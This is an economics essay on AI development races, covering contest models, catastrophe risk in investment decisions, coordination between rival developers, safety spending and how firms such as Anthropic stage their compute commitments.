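In laboratory experiments, people often spend more than these models predict. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report overspending in Tullock lotteries and in all-pay auctions with more than two players, though not necessarily in auctions between two. Proposed explanations include mistakes, slow learning, enjoyment of winning, and a wish to do better than the others. Overspending usually shrinks as people repeat a simple contest, but it didn't shrink with experience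 in some experiments with longer contests, including a tug-of-war. The experiments also confirm that weaker players get discouraged. A cap on bids can encourage them, so limiting the leaders' budgets might lead laggards to spend more.

Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, considers players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. This overconfidence makes both players spend less when there are only two, but with three or more it can make them spend more, and their total spending can even exceed the prize. The second case may apply to the AI race, which has more than two serious competitors, whose leaders seem overconfident.

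Rising costs could also increase the fraction of the prize that rivals spend. In the simple lottery, that fraction is the same whatever the prize's size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) assumes that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as it might when firms compete for scarce chips and electricity. The fraction then grows in proportion to the prize, and for very large prizes, total spending can exceed the prize itself. But firms wouldn't knowingly accept an expected loss if they could stay out, so spending is unlikely to remain above the prize unless they misjudge their chances.

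### Whether AI is a winner-take-all race

The first developer to reach transformative AI might be impossible to catch if its systems then did the research for the next generation. There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the increase. A firm that kept improving twice as fast as its rivals would turn a six-month lead into 18 months within a year.

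But METR measured one company's speed, not its speed relative to its rivals. If all the leading developers have AI that is about equally useful for research, they all accelerate and the gap stays about the same. A lead compounds only if the best system is much more useful than the second best and the leader keeps it to itself.

A leader might also use its position to hold rivals back, for instance by buying up available chips. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) models a contest between two players in which a stronger ability to suppress the other side makes a lead more valuable, so both spend more to get it. Beyond a certain point, the players start choosing their budgets at random, and average spending falls.

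The evidence against a single winner is more direct. Patel thought a firm that stopped training would lose its margins in two months, which would mean its rivals are very close. Better algorithms could let a rival with a tenth of the compute catch up with today's leader within 6 to 20 months. Open-weight models also give losers much of what the winner has. Even Amodei expects three or four firms to remain profitable. This resembles Doraszelski's second example, where easy copying makes firms spend too little.

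Competition can also reduce spending by lowering the profits firms compete for. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models AI developers' energy use. In the model, competing firms earn thinner margins and become more careful about costs, but if the market is promising enough, margins stay large enough for them to keep building the most capable systems.

How much rivals would spend depends heavily on how long the winner's lead lasts. Suppose three equal firms are certain to reach transformative AI, the first earns an extra $2.5 trillion a year until the others catch up, and all three earn the same after that. Winning is then worth only the extra income earned during the lead.

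| Winner's lead | Prize | Each of three firms spends | Share of one year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | $0.4 trillion | $0.09 trillion | 0.3 percent |
| Two years | $5 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 4 percent |
| Permanent | $50 trillion | $11 trillion | 37 percent |

No firm could raise the amount in the last row, which uses a 5 percent discount rate. If there were only a 20 percent chance that any firm would produce transformative AI, all the amounts would be a fifth as large, and the two-year lead would justify spending about 0.7 percent of GDP per firm. A race among equals therefore justifies budgets far above one percent only if firms expect either a lead of several years or a high chance of success. The present gaps between developers suggest leads of months. Firms could reasonably expect a longer lead once AI does most of the research, but nobody has seen that happen yet.

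### The argument that underinvesting is the greater risk

Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side."

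Pichai argued that building too many data centers wouldn't waste the whole investment, because they last for years and Alphabet could use them for other things. Zuckerberg worried that a company which planned for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it arrived in three. A simple calculation combines the two arguments. If a firm could recover half of a $200 billion investment that turned out to be unneeded, it would lose $100 billion. If failing to invest when it was needed meant losing a one in three chance of a $10 trillion prize, the investment would be worthwhile if the chance of needing it was above about 3 percent.

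The calculation depends almost entirely on the size of the prize and on the assumption that a firm gets nothing if it holds back. If a two-month lead were worth $400 billion, the chance would have to be over 40 percent. The argument also sets no limit on spending, since underinvesting could seem the greater risk at a spending level of $200 billion and again at $400 billion. Both men also have an interest in reassuring shareholders about money their companies have already committed.

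Heavy spending could be right for each company even if the industry as a whole is wasting money. In a Tullock lottery, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If three firms compete this way for $10 trillion, and each chooses between a $100 billion cluster and a $1 trillion one, a firm's expected profit depends on what the others build.

| Firm's own cluster | Both rivals build for $0.1 trillion | Both rivals build for $1 trillion |
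|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $7.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

The larger cluster is the better choice for each rival, whatever the others do. But if all three build it, each still has a one in three chance of winning, and each expects $2.3 trillion instead of $3.2 trillion. Together they spend an extra $2.7 trillion, and none gains an advantage. If larger clusters also brought transformative AI sooner, part of that money would not be wasted.

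*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) describes a similar trap among financial institutions that use AI to pick investments. As more of them adopt it, they find the same opportunities and compete the profits away. In the model, they keep spending more every year although their net gain is zero, because any institution that stopped would fall behind the rest. This happens only if managers suffer enough personally when they lag behind their peers. The paper calls the outcome a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in place.

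### Explaining high spending and justifying it

Rivalry can explain why companies spend so much on AI without making so much spending worthwhile, as in the example of the three clusters. Writers on the AI race often don't separate the explanation from the justification.

The first claim is enough to forecast what firms will spend. It also weakens Wachter's inference from spending to productivity, which assumes that investors at least break even on the last dollar. Investors in a contest do at least break even, but part of their return is money that rivals lose. High investment could then be consistent with much smaller productivity gains than her method implies.

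In Kuhle's model, if half the benefit of greater ability comes from outdoing others and half from real productivity, an investor's return on the last dollar invested is twice the return to everyone combined.

A single firm is better off spending than dropping out, because its rivals won't drop out too. But for people who own shares in all the competing firms, any spending that only offsets a rival's is wasted.

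Customers might still benefit from the race. Firms normally invest too little in innovation because other people get most of the value. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56 percent a year for society and 25 percent for the innovator. Rivalry could raise spending toward the level that is best for society. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that it hasn't raised spending enough. Taking rivals' strategies as given, a planner acting for society would value a small improvement in a model 17 percent more than the firm that makes it. In a simulated competition over new releases, the planner released models more often than competing firms did, while a cartel released them less often. These results come from the present market, in which several firms sell similar products, so they may not apply to a race for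 a decisive lead.

Rivalry can also change what developers spend money on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which adapts the patent-race models to AI, cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Total spending could then stay the same while developers put less into everything else, including safety research.

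In the running example, the cluster's expected gain to the world is $10 trillion, of which the firm keeps $1 trillion. If several firms spent that whole $1 trillion competing and together produced the same gain, their shareholders would gain nothing and everyone else would still gain $9 trillion, as long as rushing didn't make a disaster more likely.

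## How the risk of catastrophe changes the calculation

So far, the worst that could happen to the firm was to lose the price of its cluster. Many AI researchers think advanced AI could also kill most or all of humanity, because someone misuses it or because its developers lose control of it. Faster development leaves less time to find and fix such dangers. GATE's planner ignores this harm, but the decision rule can include it with one more term. Let Δq be the amount by which the extra spending raises the probability of a catastrophe, and let L be what the spender would lose in one. Spending more is then worthwhile only if

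B(C + ΔC) − B(C) − Δq × L > ΔC.

The size of the loss, L, depends on who is deciding. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when setting safety rules. This is nearly 120 times American GDP per person, and at the same ratio to world GDP, the lives of everyone in the world would be worth about $13,000 trillion. A firm, however, can lose only what it owns. If the firm is worth $4 trillion and building the trillion-dollar cluster adds one chance in a thousand that AI kills everyone, the expected loss from that added risk is $4 billion for the firm and about $13 trillion for the world.

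| Who is counting | Expected gain | Loss if everyone dies | Expected loss | Added risk that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $0.004 trillion | 25 percent |
| The United States | $2.7 trillion | $3,400 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 0.08 percent |
| The world | $10 trillion | $13,000 trillion | $13 trillion | 0.08 percent |

For the world, a project with an expected gain of $10 trillion now has an expected loss of $3 trillion, before counting the cost of the cluster. The firm's expected gain falls by only $4 billion, or 0.4 percent, which is much less than the likely error in its other estimates. In a catastrophe, shareholders would lose their lives as well as their money, but a board doesn't normally count that when choosing the size of a data center.

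Nobody has measured Δq, the added risk of catastrophe, for any cluster. If rivals would take the same risk anyway, one firm's cluster may add almost nothing to the total, even when the race as a whole is very dangerous. The figure of $10 million per life comes from people's choices about small risks, so it suits a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, but it leaves out people not yet born.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

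Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. His answer is to continue until

v = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Americans today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it, and g/δ is 10, so they should start. As they get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them.

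How soon v reaches 10 depends on θ from the interest-rate formula, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With θ at 1, society should continue for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. With θ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ would be 5, and society should never start in either case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds a stricter limit, with a planner who acts for everyone accepting an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent.

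Delay also has drawbacks. The world's expected gain of $10 trillion already includes the growth that people would lose by waiting, but not the improvements in health. Jones finds that if AI also lowers ordinary mortality, society should accept much larger risks, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer.

About 60 million people die each year. If transformative AI halved that number, the cluster's 20 percent chance of bringing it forward by two years would save 12 million lives on average, or about 0.15 percent of humanity. The cluster could then add a risk of about 0.22 percent before it did more harm than good, nearly three times as much as in the table. This calculation favors speed, since most people who die in a given year are old and would gain fewer years than the average person would lose in a catastrophe. Even so, someone could reasonably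 want the cluster built if they think the added risk is one in a thousand, but not if they think it is one in a hundred.

### When two firms would stop

Firms would also stop at some level of danger, though not at the level society would choose. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each advance at a steady pace until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger comes from developing the technology and depends only on the firm that is further ahead. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but once both have stopped, they keep earning and face no further risk.

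A firm prefers to continue as long as

π′/π > λ,

where π is its profit, π′ is how fast that profit rises as its own technology advances, and λ is the hazard rate, the rate at which disaster arrives. If another month of development would raise all later profits by 2 percent and has a 1 percent chance of ending them, the firm carries on. The number of lives at stake doesn't appear in this condition.

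Rivalry raises a firm's gain from advancing, because the firm also takes customers from its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if we take their unit of time as a year, better technology raises profit by 30 percent a year, and customers taken from an equal rival add another 50 percent. The hazard rate of a disaster starts at 0.2 a year and keeps rising. If technology didn't affect how customers were divided, the firms would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3, after about a year. When they compete for customers, they can continue until it reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years. The chance of a disaster before they stop rises from 22 to 78 percent.

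Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never go beyond this point if they can see immediately when a rival stops. Past it, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. The heads of two leading developers have described a similar preference. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard.

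The result changes when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that has stopped loses customers to a rival that hasn't noticed, and the rival's continued progress could still cause a disaster. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race on until disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the average delay has to exceed 15 years for this to happen, which is far longer than AI developers would need to notice that a rival had stopped releasing better models. But the example assumes a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. If the danger is smaller, firms have more to gain by racing, so a shorter delay could be enough to keep them racing.

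Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong enough, both always race to ruin. If it is weaker, they might both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Two reasonable firms are almost certain to stop only when trust is high.

Better monitoring can at first make it harder for rivals to stop. In the same example, a firm might see only an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. The two can still agree to stop on a fixed date if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If the news arrives faster, each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months.

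### When rivals deploy at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, reaches a bleaker result. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI. Deployment costs I. With probability p the system is safe, and the country that deployed it wins a prize V. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

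first to deploy: pV − (1 − p)D − I

second: −(1 − p)D.

The disaster term is the same on both lines, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better than going second whenever pV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be. But going first is better than nobody deploying only if pV also covers the expected loss from a disaster. Tan calls the range between those two values of the prize the suicide region, in which both countries want to deploy although both would be better off if neither did.

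Suppose that deployment costs $1 trillion, that the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, and that a disaster would cost each country $50 trillion. The suicide region then covers prizes from $1.1 trillion to $6.7 trillion. With a prize of $5 trillion, a country that deploys expects to lose $1.5 trillion, but it would expect to lose $5 trillion if its rival deployed instead. A more costly disaster widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify deployment without making either country more willing to wait. A planner who counted both countries' losses would deploy only for a prize of at least $12.2 trillion.

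The risk of disaster cancels out only if, when one country waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. It no longer cancels if waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, or give it time to make its system safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop because each can see the other's restraint and respond to it. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation holds once the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his describes countries already in one. His result is therefore strongest at the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and there is no time left to negotiate.

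Sharing the prize would remove the suicide region. In the example, the second-place country would have to receive about 45 percent of the prize. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system forfeit a deposit of twice D ($100 trillion in the example), though he accepts that nobody could pay it.

### Three developers under a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, quantifies how much rivalry speeds up AI development. Gan studies a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Each devotes a fixed 5 percent to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety researchers learn more every month, so a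 slower developer is better prepared when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

Each developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard over the period by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × w.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and w is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner of the race, which Gan sets at one half. κ, about 7.5 percent, is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning. The first term is 0.75 percent rather than 0.25 because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. The second term, 7.5 percent, comes from the competition to win the race. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three, the delay would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, since nobody's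 odds of winning would change.

Three developers racing each other spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance would still be 47 percent.

Gan estimates how much of the gap comes from the contest by removing the contest while each developer still ignores the danger to the others. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that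 ignores two thirds of the damage responds three times as strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and set κ to match. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those don't assume that developers race at full speed.

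A common rule wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from building a trillion-dollar cluster. In the model, developers' computing power doubles every six months regardless of what they decide, and customers get whatever research doesn't use. Under the 69-month rule, research gets only 0.06 percent of the total, or about $600 million worth of equipment on a $1 trillion cluster. Total investment in AI could therefore go far above one percent of GDP while the largest training run stayed very small.

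### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

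Gan finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI and each of them still gains as much as before from getting ahead. It could still make the race safer. If audits led every developer to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Developers would use part of that gain to go faster, raising the share devoted to research from half to three quarters. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

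Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. By Gan's reasoning, a law that required only the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed. If only one of the three developers committed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 percent.

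### Whether a careful developer should lead

Some developers defend speed on the grounds that they are safer than whoever would otherwise lead. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones gives this as a reason that a developer might keep racing. Tan calls the extra incentive a saviour premium and calculates it as

D × (p_self − p_rival),

the cost of a disaster multiplied by how much safer the developer thinks it is. In the earlier example, a country that rated its own system 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 88 percent likely would have a premium of $1 trillion. That would cover the whole cost of deployment even if the prize were worth nothing. The people most worried about a disaster would therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

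If the developer is right about its own safety, society also benefits. Under the values used for the trillion-dollar cluster, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $13 trillion to the world, more than the expected gain from getting transformative AI sooner. As Tan points out, a leader that can verify its rivals are far behind would also have time to stop and make its system safe. But a rival that learned how close the leader was to transformative AI might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

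Every developer can believe that its rivals are more dangerous. Tan attributes similar reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and they can't all be right. A careful developer also has to consider that building a larger cluster may lead rivals to build larger ones too. The argument for spending more to keep a lead is reasonable for a developer that would really use that lead to slow down, but anyone who wants to spend more has a motive to make it.

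### Spending on safety

The risk of catastrophe can also justify spending on safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones estimates that if the risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how much the spending lowers the risk. As a precedent, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

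To include effectiveness, he shows that the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the probability of extinction, η is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180. With cautious values of 1 percent for δ and 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so a country should spend a little under 2 percent of its income.

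In Jones's full model, η depends on how much the country has already spent. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. For the United States, that is about $2.4 trillion, enough to pay for more than two $1 trillion clusters every year. These figures exclude any value placed on future generations.

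In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend on safety was zero, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, a risk of one in a thousand would be too small to justify any spending on safety. The same risk was large enough to make the cluster a bad investment for the world, since not building it avoids the danger and gives up only its benefits. The estimate is weakest on how much spending reduces the risk, because Jones chose those values for illustration and nobody knows whether safety researchers could make good use of even a tenth of $2.4 trillion a year.

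A firm would pay much less to reduce the risk. Halving a 1 percent risk is worth about $20 billion to a firm with a market value of $4 trillion, and the firm would prefer that its rivals paid. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. The tax would also make large clusters more expensive.

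## Why firms commit the money in stages

A firm can ruin itself financially by ordering more computing power than its customers will pay for. In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei had a hunch that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two, and Patel thought anyone who believed this should want the biggest data center they could get.

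Amodei answered with the example of Anthropic, whose revenue had risen tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If the trend continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide in early 2026 how much compute to have in 2027. If he ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy.

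He was more confident in the technology than in how soon customers would pay for it. Even if an AI could invent a cure for every disease, companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and regulators would have to approve them. He thought the trillions in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or at most five. Meanwhile, an order of $1 trillion a year for five years would commit the company to $5 trillion.

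### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

The $800 billion case is less clearly fatal than Amodei made it sound. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and the sale raised another $81 billion in November. That would cover a $200 billion gap for a year, and a company with $800 billion in revenue could probably borrow more. Amodei's other two cases are much worse. Against a bill of $1 trillion, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

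Nobody sells a hedge large enough to cover a developer's losses if AI adoption is slow. A developer with too many chips could rent them to others. But if customers were buying less AI than developers had expected, other developers would have spare chips too, and rents would fall just when the firm needed the money.

Contracts that a firm can cancel give some protection. According to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns a competing AI developer, and PitchBook estimated that moving elsewhere in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

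Most of the company's commitments are firmer than that. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, of the total, the company owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its customers have promised far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

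Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. Its commitments are consistent with that plan. After the first year, they average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by October 31, 2026. An increase of less than half over several years would be enough to match those payments, although revenue must also cover salaries and all other expenses.

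Buying too little computing is also costly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher rates than it pays under long contracts. Even if it paid double, the extra cost was about $2.5 billion. A shortage can also drive customers to competitors and leave less computing for research. Those losses are harder to estimate, but the total would have to be enormous to match the $750 billion or $900 billion a year that Anthropic would be short in Amodei's worse cases.

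### The value of waiting

In economics, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck sets out the standard theory, which concerns investments that a firm can't undo. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to learn more first. An expected profit above zero therefore isn't enough to justify investing now, because the firm might expect a larger profit if it waited.

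Suppose a firm can invest $1 trillion in a cluster. There is a 30 percent chance that the cluster returns $3 trillion and a 70 percent chance that it returns only $0.2 trillion. If the firm invests now, its expected profit, in trillions of dollars, is

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.04.

Now suppose that it can first spend $0.1 trillion on a smaller project that reveals which case holds. It then builds the large cluster only in the good case, and expects

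0.3 × (3 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.5.

Spending in stages leaves the firm $0.46 trillion better off on average. It pays $0.1 trillion to avoid a 70 percent chance of losing $0.8 trillion, which is an expected loss of $0.56 trillion. A forecaster who saw only the first calculation would conclude that the firm should spend 3 percent of US GDP at once. In the second calculation, the firm starts with a tenth of that amount and most likely never spends the rest.

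Greater uncertainty makes staging more attractive. If the good case returned $3.4 trillion and the bad one almost nothing, the average return would be the same and investing now would still earn $0.04 trillion. The staged plan would be worth $0.62 trillion, because the firm would receive the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves more generally that for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, spreading out the possible outcomes without changing their average raises the value of waiting or running a pilot, but not the value of committing at once.

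Tewari also finds that rapid progress can be a reason to wait, because an early adopter may be stuck with a system that captures only a fraction of later improvements. Ignoring what the adopter learns, faster progress favors waiting whenever that fraction is smaller than the chance that the adopter would want to invest later, which is 30 percent in the cluster example. But an existing cluster can run better algorithms, even though it can't get better chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and chips give 35 percent more computation per dollar, the owner of last year's cluster gets about two thirds of the combined gain. Faster progress is therefore a weaker reason to postpone a cluster than to postpone software that a company has to rebuild for every new model.

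The planner in the GATE model still invests about 15 percent of world output even when how far automation can go is uncertain. Unlike a firm, however, the planner can't go bankrupt, and no rival or customer can leave it with an unpaid bill.

### When a rival might get there first

Waiting costs more if somebody else can take the prize in the meantime. Let x be the chance that a rival does so while the firm is still learning. We assume that the firm finds out before it spends the $1 trillion, and that it would have beaten the rival by building at once. The two plans are then equally good when

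0.3 × (1 − x) × 2 − 0.1 = 0.04,

which gives x ≈ 77 percent. For any smaller chance, the firm should learn first.

This result depends heavily on the size of the prize. The gain from learning first comes from avoiding the bad case, so it stays at $0.46 trillion however large the good case is. The expected loss from being late grows with the prize. If the good case returns V trillion dollars, the firm should wait only as long as

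x < 0.46 / (0.3 × (V − 1)).

The firm should stop waiting once x reaches 17 percent if the prize is $10 trillion, or 3 percent if it is $50 trillion. Two executives who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about whether to wait if one sees AI as a large but ordinary business and the other sees it as the last invention humans need to make.

The chance that a rival wins while a firm waits also depends on whether the rival is waiting. Suppose two firms face the $10 trillion prize, and that whoever builds first takes all of it, but they share it if they build together. If both learn first, each expects $1.1 trillion. But if only one learns first, the other can build at once and expect $2.14 trillion. If both build at once, each expects only $0.64 trillion. Both would do better if they both learned first, but neither wants to be the only one to do so. With the original $3 trillion prize,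 a firm whose rival is learning does very slightly better by learning too.

Earlier work on investment races found that rivalry can lead firms either to invest sooner or to hold back. As Tan recounts, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in 1985 analyzed races in which each firm moves earlier to avoid coming second, until leading is worth no more than following. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that rivals may both hold back if the uncertainty is great enough. For general AI, Tan thinks waiting is worth almost nothing, because the country that comes second would get almost nothing. The gaps between developers are currently too short to support the same claim about companies, though a firm that expects AI to speed up its own research may believe the gaps will widen. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the use of AI to speed up research its central business plan, and as warning that the company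 will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

Amodei and Patel disagreed about the same trade-off. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. A reckless rival is less dangerous if it runs out of money, but it remains a threat if it succeeds before its bills come due, or if its creditors take over a cluster that still works.

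### What a small cluster can't teach

The example assumed that a $100 billion project reveals for certain whether the large one will pay. Suppose instead that it gives the right answer with probability a, whichever case holds, and that the firm follows its advice. The expected profit is then

0.3 × a × 2 − 0.7 × (1 − a) × 0.8 − 0.1.

The staged plan is still worth about $0.27 trillion at 80 percent accuracy, but at 60 percent it is worth no more than investing immediately. Results from a smaller cluster could easily be that unreliable for predicting a threshold that only a larger one would cross. They are probably a better guide to demand, since a firm can see what customers pay for the resulting model.

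Tewari distinguishes between what a firm learns from a pilot and what it learns by running the full system. Engineers who have kept a hundred thousand chips working together know a good deal about running a million, but some faults appear only at the larger scale. When most of the useful knowledge comes from the full system, a pilot is a poor substitute, so the firm has a reason to commit earlier.

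Long lead times are another reason to act early. Situational Awareness reported in 2024 that chips might take a year to arrive, while power, land and permits took much longer. Aschenbrenner thought that efficient gas plants would take about two years to build and a large nuclear plant a decade. If a firm waited to learn before starting a two-year build, its profit would come later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the value of the staged plan in the example would fall from $0.5 trillion to about $0.4 trillion. That is still far better than investing at once, but the danger is that the delay gives a rival two more years to win.

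A firm can shorten the delay by buying the slow parts first. Aschenbrenner estimated that gas generators for the 100-gigawatt, trillion-dollar cluster would cost about $100 billion, while chips make up roughly half the price of a cluster. The firm could therefore secure the power for a tenth of the total and order the chips only when the evidence looked good. If it changed its mind, it could sell the electricity. The chips are harder to resell at a good price because they lose value as soon as better ones appear.

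### Revenue as the test

AI developers mostly learn whether a larger cluster will be profitable by selling the model trained on the last one. Under revenue gating, the income from each tenfold scale-up funds the next or persuades investors to fund it. For example, the roughly $500 million cluster behind GPT-4 led to billions of dollars in yearly sales for OpenAI and Microsoft, which made clusters costing billions look reasonable.

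Aschenbrenner forecast that a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, assuming that sales kept doubling every six months. Starting from OpenAI's $2 billion a year in February 2024, that pace reaches $100 billion slightly later, around the end of 2026. The actual figures have been close to that pace.

| Date | Doubling every six months | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
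| End of 2025 | $25 billion | more than $20 billion | about $10 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | about $50 billion | $81 billion |

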